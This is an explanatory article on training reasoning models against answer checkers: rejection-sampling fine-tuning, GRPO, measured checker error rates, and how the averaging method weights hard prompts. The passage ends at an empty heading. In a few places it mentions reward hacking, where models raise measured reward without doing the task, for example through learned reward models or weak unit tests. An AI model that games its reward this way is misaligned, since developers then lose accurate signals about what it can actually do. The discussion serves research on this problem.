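# Training reasoning models on verified answers: whether filtering by correctness biases what is learned

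## How reasoning models are trained on checked answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check: mathematics with a known result, programs with tests, and formal proofs. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. In the basic version, the program grades only the answer, not the reasoning trace.

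The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *verifier* is the program or model that marks a response as passing or failing, and the *reward* is that verdict as a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each prompt has a *success rate*, p, which is the probability that the policy's response to it is correct. p can't be observed directly, only estimated by sampling the policy several times and counting the correct responses. *Verifier-filtered training* means any method in which the verdict decides which reasoning traces the model learns from, or how heavily each one counts.

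### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training (Lambert, 2026), gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The training program draws this prompt from a pool and samples several responses from the model being trained. Because sampling is random, the responses differ. For example, one lists the primes and adds them correctly, while another leaves out 19 and gets 58. Each response puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that a simple text search can find. The verifier extracts this answer and compares it with the stored answer, 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the reasoning that comes before the answer.

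The comparison must recognize equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2. For its evaluations, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, specifies a grader that rounds numbers where necessary and parses expressions with SymPy, a computer-algebra library.

After the answers are checked, the training program either keeps the passing traces and discards the rest, or weights each trace by its verdict. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or part of a word) in the kept or favoured traces more probable. The updated model generates new traces, and the process repeats. According to Lambert, this type of training can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples goes through its examples once or twice.

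### Where the methods differ

A stronger model, called the teacher, can write the traces instead of the model being trained. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a setup in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes a fixed number of responses to each question, for instance ten, and a filter drops every response whose answer differs from the reference. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family learned more from a larger sibling's correct solutions than from its own, probably because the sibling had solved more of the problems. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, the student also picks up the teacher's way of breaking up a problem, its manner of expressing uncertainty and its habits about when to stop. The share of a teacher's traces that pass the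 filter estimates the teacher's success rate, not the student's.

The type of checker also varies, and each type verifies something different. Answer matching checks only the final answer. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so they verify its behaviour only on those inputs. Some setups require the program to pass every test, while others give partial credit. A proof checker, such as the one for Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, checks every step of a formal proof. Li and colleagues conclude that correctness is relative to the verifier. "Correct" in a training set means that a particular version of a checking program, with its own rules for extracting and normalising answers, returned a pass.

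Developers also differ in how they use the verifier's verdict. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), they keep passing traces as ordinary training examples and discard failing ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verdict is the reward, and failing traces also affect training because the update pushes the model away from them. A developer can also store the verdicts as labels and train a second model, called an outcome reward model, to predict them. This model can then score responses in place of the verifier.

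### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of the loop for language models in *STaR*, which aimed to teach reasoning without a large collection of human-written reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a data set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process using the improved model to write the rationales. The filter assumes, as the paper states openly, that rationales leading to correct answers "are of better quality than those that lead to incorrect answers". The trained model reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. This is good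 evidence that the kept rationales were useful for raising accuracy, but weaker evidence about the quality of their reasoning, because the filter checked only the answers.

With this method, the model could not learn from problems it never solved, so it eventually stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the answer before it wrote its reasoning, but that approach had its own drawbacks.

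Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave RFT its name and simplified the procedure to a single round in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 responses to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They discarded responses with wrong answers or with arithmetic that failed a check in Python, then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. Most of the correct traces were duplicates by this measure. Their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 53 correct traces per question but only about five distinct ones, and fine-tuning on those raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced nearly 89 correct traces per question, but fewer than three were distinct, and fine-tuning on them did not improve its accuracy.

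With ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues returned to training in repeated rounds. In each round, they sampled 32 responses per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, filtered them, and fine-tuned the base model afresh. They kept at most ten solutions per problem because easy problems would otherwise fill the training set. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times the samples. On programming problems, the second round lowered test scores, which they attributed to overfitting on a small problem set. These methods are similar enough that Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, treat "STaR" and "RFT" as two names for the same method.

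All of these methods learn only from successes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, learns from failures as well. Reinforcement learning works better when it asks how far a response beat expectations than when it asks for the raw reward, and the standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to supply the expectation. GRPO takes it from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

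A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. Every token in response i receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, within limits that stop the policy from moving too far at once.

In *DeepSeekMath*, each group held 64 responses, and the rewards came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on labels from an answer check. The now-familiar version, described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses the verifier's 1 or 0 directly as the reward. DeepSeek made that change in R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to GRPO, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format and no worked examples to imitate. Its developers avoided a learned reward model because they had found it open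 to reward hacking in large runs, according to a case study of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task, or while doing less of it.

DeepSeek-R1's developers used correctness checks twice, first as a reward during a round of GRPO and then to select data for fine-tuning. They sampled responses from the GRPO-trained model, selected the best, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 of other kinds. A final round of reinforcement learning added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

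### A recipe from 2026

The leading laboratories do not publish their full recipes. Lambert describes a shift in the public ones towards training separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then merging their skills into one model. Filtering by correctness has also moved earlier. Before training starts, many developers have the starting model attempt each problem several times, say 16, and keep only the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

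*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zyphra trained a small reasoning model with supervised training, in which long reasoning traces made up three quarters of the mixture, followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used 84,604 mathematics, puzzle and answer-combining prompts, all with a prior pass rate of at most 0.75 and most with a much lower one. At each update, the model generated 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. The median response in the first stage was around 17,600 tokens long. A verifier scored nearly all responses 1 or 0, with an adjustment that favoured shorter correct answers. Only the last stage, which tuned chat and instruction-following, relied on a learned reward model.

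Washbourne and colleagues also changed the advantage formula. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but they divided by the mean in every stage except that last one, to get a stronger signal from hard prompts.

### Two prompts, eight samples each

For example, suppose the pool holds an easy prompt with a success rate of 0.9 and a hard one with a success rate of 0.1, and the policy responds to each 8 times. On average, 7.2 responses to the easy prompt and 0.8 responses to the hard one are correct. A filter that keeps every correct response therefore builds a training set with nine easy traces for each hard one. There is also a 43% chance (0.9 to the eighth power) that the hard prompt contributes no traces.

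The same imbalance appears in real training runs. Over ten rounds on a set of science questions, Koh and colleagues found easy questions that entered training 10 to 13 times and hard ones that entered once or twice. Capping the number of traces per prompt, as ReST-EM does, reduces the imbalance. With 32 samples per prompt, a cap of ten would lower the ratio in the example from 9:1 to about 3:1.

Methods that weight traces behave differently. The table shows the weight on a single trace when 7 of the 8 responses to the easy prompt and 1 of the 8 responses to the hard prompt are correct. For each prompt, this is the most likely outcome that includes both correct and incorrect responses.

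| Method | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (RFT) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Division by group mean (ZAYA1-8B) | +0.14 | −1 | +7 | −1 |

A rare success on the hard prompt counts seven times as much as a routine success on the easy one under GRPO, and 49 times as much under division by the mean. When all eight responses get the same verdict, each one's difference from the group mean is zero, so the prompt has no effect on the update. This happens in about 43% of draws for either prompt.

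Whether any of this amounts to bias depends on what someone wants to measure. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling differs from the target quantity:

bias = (average value of the estimate) − (target quantity)

If the verifier makes no mistakes, the fraction of the eight responses to the hard prompt that pass averages 0.1, which is the success rate. The fraction is therefore an unbiased estimate of that rate, even though no single draw of eight can give exactly 0.1. If half the correct responses to the hard prompt rely on invalid reasoning, the chance that a response is both correct and sound is 0.05. The fraction that pass still averages 0.1, so on average it overstates this chance by a factor of two.

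Training on verified answers raises three questions. The first is whether the labels are right, since a verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The second is what selecting on those labels changes, since it removes failed traces and leaves more traces from easy prompts than from hard ones. The third is what the model learns from the remaining traces, since each contains extensive working but only the final answer was checked.

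## How often checkers are wrong, and what random errors do to training

A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. In the prime-number problem, where the right answer is 77, accepting 58 would be a false positive, and rejecting "77." because of the full stop would be a false negative. The false-positive rate, FP, is the fraction of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate, FN, is the fraction of correct responses that it rejects. As before, "correct" refers only to the final answer, not the steps.

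### From error rates to the training signal

Let *true* be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, either 1 or 0. A correct response passes with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one passes with probability FP. One formula covers both cases:

E[observed | true] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true

E is the average over the verifier's errors. The formula assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct, not on its wording, length or format. It doesn't cover errors that a model can learn to trigger, which lead to reward hacking. Averaging over all the policy's responses to a prompt gives the expected pass rate, FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p. The pass rate is a biased estimate of the success rate p unless the two kinds of error cancel.

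This bias does less damage in training than in measurement, because GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. In a large group, the expected difference between a response's reward and the group average is

(FP + J × true) − (FP + J × p) = J × (true − p), where J = 1 − FP − FN

The constant FP appears in both brackets and cancels, leaving the error-free signal multiplied by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

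GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors shrink the average update for a prompt without changing its direction. The errors multiply the update by J and by the ratio of the error-free standard deviation to the noisy one.

For example, suppose a checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives, so J is 0.95. On the earlier easy prompt, with a success rate of 0.9, 90% of all responses are correct and pass, while 0.5% are wrong and pass (5% of the remaining 10%). About 0.6% of the accepted responses are therefore wrong. On the hard prompt, with a success rate of 0.1, 10% of responses are correct and pass and 4.5% are wrong and pass, so about 31% of the accepted responses are wrong. At a success rate of 0.01, it would be 83%. The checker's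 error rates are the same in all three cases, but the model gives more wrong answers on harder prompts, so they make up a larger share of the responses that pass.

RFT trains the model to imitate these wrong responses. GRPO still makes wrong responses less likely on average, because the checker rejects 95% of them in this example. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, the errors weaken the GRPO update by about 3% on the easy prompt and 19% on the hard one.

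### Measured error rates

Many studies report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, rather than the false-positive rate. Precision depends on the prompts as well as the checker. In the example above, it is 99.4% on the easy prompt and 69% on the hard one. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, is 1 − FN.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that whether a checker errs mostly by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

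Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three common mathematics checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. On four sets of mathematics problems, precision was about 0.99 or higher, while recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. One checker rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key gave π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. Precision was high partly because the tested model was strong, since a weaker one would give the checkers more wrong answers to accept.

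Small changes in a checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, and tested four checker configurations on them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Real models don't produce such variants at the same rates, so these figures are not the false-negative rates of a training run. Xin also found that one checker produced false positives because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

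Unit tests cover only some inputs, so their mistakes are mostly wrong programs that they accept. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the public tests in several sets of programming problems. On the TACO set, the tests caught 88% of the wrong programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were still wrong. On CodeContests, the tests caught 91%, and only 20.7% of the programs that passed were wrong. The tests caught errors at similar rates, so most of the difference comes from the difficulty of the problems. The figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were correct on TACO, compared with about 25% on CodeContests.

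The test suites that developers use for training have gaps too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang points out that the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors are not random. Adding tests can also make a suite reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

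A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. If the translation into formal language contains contradictory assumptions, for example, any conclusion follows from them, and a valid proof is rewarded without solving the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some of the faulty statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. These figures count defects, so they don't give an error rate.

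Other symbolic checkers have been more reliable. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a separate checking program for each theorem. One of the researchers then judged 177 of the trained models' outputs by hand and found that none of the errors came from a faulty checking program. With a sample of that size, the true fault rate could still be 1% to 2%.

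Language models that act as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Judges do even worse on their own answers. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look for errors in its own answers to olympiad problems, it found errors in only 12.5% of the wrong ones. Some judges do accept few wrong answers. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests, AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

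The table shows these rates on one scale. The last column applies each checker's rates to the hard prompt, where 90% of responses are wrong before filtering.

| Checker and test material | FP | FN | J | Wrong share of accepted responses | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matching, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Public unit tests, TACO | 12.1% | 0% | 0.88 | 52% | Xu and colleagues |
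| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 23% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 78% | Cai and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code from APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 86% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B judging itself, OlympiadBench | 87.5% | about 0.5% | about 0.12 | 89% | Xu and colleagues |

The rates come from different models and problems, so small differences between them mean little. They are also averages over prompts of varying difficulty. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier with no reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. J was therefore lower on the problems where correct responses were already rare.

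### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. In their simplest model, every response is either good or bad, and GRPO changes the success rate at the speed

dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the success rate climbs towards 1. If J is zero, it drifts at random. If J is below zero, it falls towards 0. As long as J is positive, errors slow training without changing where it ends. With J at 0.5, for instance, training takes roughly twice as long.

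To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after 1,410 steps with error-free rewards. With J at 0.7 it reached 18.6%, and with J at 0.3 it reached 16.0% or 14.6%, depending on the type of error. It barely improved with J at zero, reaching 13.4%, and fell to 0.16% with J at −0.1. These results strongly support the prediction about the sign of J. They provide little evidence about where accuracy would eventually settle, because the runs stopped before it levelled off.

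One reason to doubt that noisy training eventually matches error-free training is that many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so training settles at a lower success rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this result is strictly worse than with error-free rewards, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own analysis.

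The other reason is experimental. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors and increasing numbers of samples per prompt. The extra samples had sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the accuracy gap. Taking more samples per prompt is not the same as training for longer, so this isn't a direct refutation, but it does suggest that more computing power alone can't make up for the lost accuracy.

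The two experiments also differ in which errors did more harm. At the same J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model did worse with false positives (14.6%) than with false negatives (16.0%), while on GSM8K accuracy fell faster with false negatives. The standard deviation in GRPO's formula may explain the difference. With J at 0.3 and large groups, the update on a hard prompt with a success rate of 0.1 keeps 53% of its error-free size if all the errors are false negatives, but only 20% if they are all false positives. On an easy prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the two percentages swap. With groups of eight, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. Most of Rad and colleagues' prompts were hard for their model, whereas GSM8K's grade-school problems are probably closer to the easy case.

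### How much random error costs in practice

Low error rates reduce scores only slightly. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after GRPO training with clean verdicts. Adding 5% false positives lowered the score to 47.6%, and 10% lowered it to 46.8%. The same rates of false negatives gave 48.2% and 47.8%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

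Some models learn despite far more errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. With 50% inverted, which makes J zero, it didn't learn.

Other models fail at much lower error rates. In the same series of experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted, even though J was still 0.4. The formula predicts only slower learning at that value. However, it describes the average update, and a model that rarely succeeds gets a weak average signal that random variation can easily outweigh. What a model learned before reinforcement learning also seems to matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained with noisy rewards and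 other weak forms of supervision, and attributes the difference between them to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama's behaviour under reinforcement learning came to resemble Qwen's.

El Mansouri and colleagues found a similarly wide range of losses on MATH when the checker had a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40% (J = 0.3). Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 24.9% for Qwen3-4B but by only 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B. These runs used a KL penalty and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the setup probably accounts for part of the larger losses.

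It also matters whether errors hit whole groups or single responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and randomly inverted the verdicts for entire groups. Validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses, up to 2.9 points at the 20% rate. Inverting verdicts for individual responses did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors, although some of these figures are averages of only two runs.

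The reason is how GRPO compares responses. Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A, where A is the clean advantage. A group with only wrong responses has no effect on training, inverted or not. Errors in checking individual responses can create differences in reward where there were none. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct response would get. With a 5% false-positive rate, about a third of all-wrong groups of eight contain at least one such error. The effects of these errors cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier.

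### Random rewards that improved Qwen2.5-Math

One result seems to contradict the whole analysis. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so that J was zero. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, since probabilities stop at 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code that it doesn't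 run. During training with spurious rewards, the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

A competing explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the model.

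These explanations are partly compatible. Contamination could explain why this model's MATH-500 scores are so easy to raise, and clipping could be what raises them. None of the explanations requires random rewards to carry information about correctness, so the result doesn't contradict the J formula, but it does show that a model's score can rise for reasons the formula leaves out. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, which is evidence that contamination explains much of the result.

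The dispute weakens other evidence that training tolerates errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The experiment with 40% of rewards inverted also trained a Qwen model, and tested it on MATH-500. But that model failed to learn when 50% were inverted, so the correct rewards must have contributed to its improvement at 40%.

### Correcting for known error rates

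If a developer knows the error rates, there are two standard ways to adjust for them. A backward correction reverses the formula for the average observed reward:

corrected = (observed − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With 5% false positives and no false negatives, the corrected reward is 1 for a pass and −0.053 for a fail. A wrong response passes 5% of the time and fails 95% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.053 = 0, which is its true reward. The corrected reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true one, but it has more variance because dividing by J magnifies every remaining error. For a judge with a J of 0.5, the gap between a pass and a fail doubles.

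This correction has no effect when applied directly to GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Because they use one pair of error rates for the whole data set, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but can't change which responses in a group the update favours.

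With artificial errors on GSM8K, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the extra weight on the reward could be another explanation. With real scoring models, whose error rates they estimated from held-out examples, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 6.7 points. Half of the held-out examples contained deliberately altered answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

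Most of these gains are within ordinary variation between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the version of the correction that GRPO's normalization cancels. Their proof implies that this should match uncorrected training, yet one such run scored 72.8% while the uncorrected run scored 76.5%. Six of the eight gains with real scoring models are smaller than this 3.7-point difference.

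Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It can work by giving each accepted response a weight of FN and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − FN). A correct response then has an average weight of (1 − FN) × FN − FN × (1 − FN) = 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of −J for any false-positive rate. On average, the update pushes wrong responses down and doesn't push correct ones either way, without dividing by J. Developers can estimate FN during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a second, more flexible verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the artificial errors depended on answer format. With real verifiers, corrections of this kind added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

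A better verifier produces gains of a similar size. Huang and colleagues added a small language model that re-examined every response their rule-based checker had rejected. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues dealt with unreliable passes by training only on rejected responses, in groups where at least one response had passed. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO.

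The corrections fail when the answer key contains the model's own mistakes. Suppose the key for the prime-number problem says 58, the result of leaving out 19. Responses that answer 77 now fail, and those that answer 58 pass. On this prompt FN is 1 and J is negative. A correction based on average rates for the whole data set still uses a positive J, so it reinforces the push towards 58. An arbitrary wrong key, such as 4,312, would do much less harm. The model would almost never produce that number, so every response would fail and the model would learn nothing from the prompt under GRPO. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a wrong label affects training only if the model can produce the answer it rewards.

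Answer keys can contain such errors when a model writes them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct labels with a model's own wrong answers. Training on these labels lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction didn't help, even with the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was checking the labels again.

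## What a model maximizes when only correct answers are kept

Even if the verifier never makes a mistake, what the model learns to maximize depends on how the training program averages its samples. The same correct responses can train it to maximize the success rate p, the logarithm of p, or another function of p. All of these functions increase with p, so for a single prompt, maximizing any of them means raising p. Across many prompts, they differ in how much weight they give to the hard ones.

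### Three objectives from the same samples

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning on y moves the model's parameters along the gradient ∇log π(y), the direction that raises the probability of y fastest. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct responses. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), its gradient is

∇p = E[reward × ∇log π(y)]

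where E averages over the policy's own responses. A program can therefore sample M responses, add up ∇log π(y) for the correct ones, and divide by M. The result is an unbiased estimate of ∇p. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and it maximizes the average success rate over the prompts.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what happens when the program divides by something else. If it divides by the number of correct responses, it averages over those responses alone, and

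E[∇log π(y) | y is correct] = ∇p / p = ∇log p

This average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p, as long as at least one response is correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a very large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, so the expected update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. In a small group, subtracting the mean adds its own bias.

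In all three cases, the expected update is ∇p times a weight that depends only on p. The table shows these weights for the earlier easy and hard prompts. The last column gives the weight when the program draws only eight samples.

| Method | Objective | Weight on ∇p | Easy prompt (p = 0.9) | Hard prompt (p = 0.1) | Hard prompt, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
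| Average over correct responses | log p | 1/p | 1.11 | 10 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.3 |

Only the ratio between the prompts' weights matters here, because changing the learning rate rescales a whole row. Maximizing log p gives the hard prompt nine times the weight of the easy one, while the other two objectives weight them equally. GRPO gives each correct trace more weight on the hard prompt, but in a large group correct traces on that prompt are rarer by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. GRPO's weight also rises again for very easy prompts. At a success rate of 0.99 it is about 10, the same as at 0.01, whereas the weight for log p at 0.99 is 1.01.

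### Groups with no correct response

When none of the M responses is correct, there is nothing to average, and the program skips the prompt. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When that happens, the average over correct responses has the expected value ∇p / p, so the expected update overall is

(1 − (1 − p)^M) / p × ∇p

On the hard prompt with eight samples, the chance of at least one success is 0.57, so the weight falls from 10 to 5.7. On the easy prompt it stays at 1.11. With a single sample, every prompt has a weight of 1, which is the same as maximizing plain reward. The weight can never exceed the number of samples, M, so with eight samples a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets a weight of 7.7 instead of 100.

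The average over correct responses is therefore a biased estimate of ∇log p, and the bias is largest on the hardest prompts. It is also an unbiased estimate of something else. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this objective as

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + … + pass@M / M

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. As M grows, the gradient of this sum approaches ∇log p. More samples per prompt usually make an estimate less noisy without changing what it estimates. Here they also change the objective, from p towards log p.

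Davis and Recht describe removing the bias by sampling each prompt until a fixed number of correct responses appear. This takes ten samples per correct response on average for the hard prompt, and the sampling never ends for a prompt the model can't solve.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called MaxRL, which keeps M fixed. MaxRL uses the same advantage formula as ZAYA1-8B, dividing by the group's mean reward. Because it skips groups with no correct response, subtracting the mean slightly changes the expected weight, to the one for M − 1 samples. On the hard prompt with groups of eight, that weight is 5.2.

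### One pool of traces or one average per prompt

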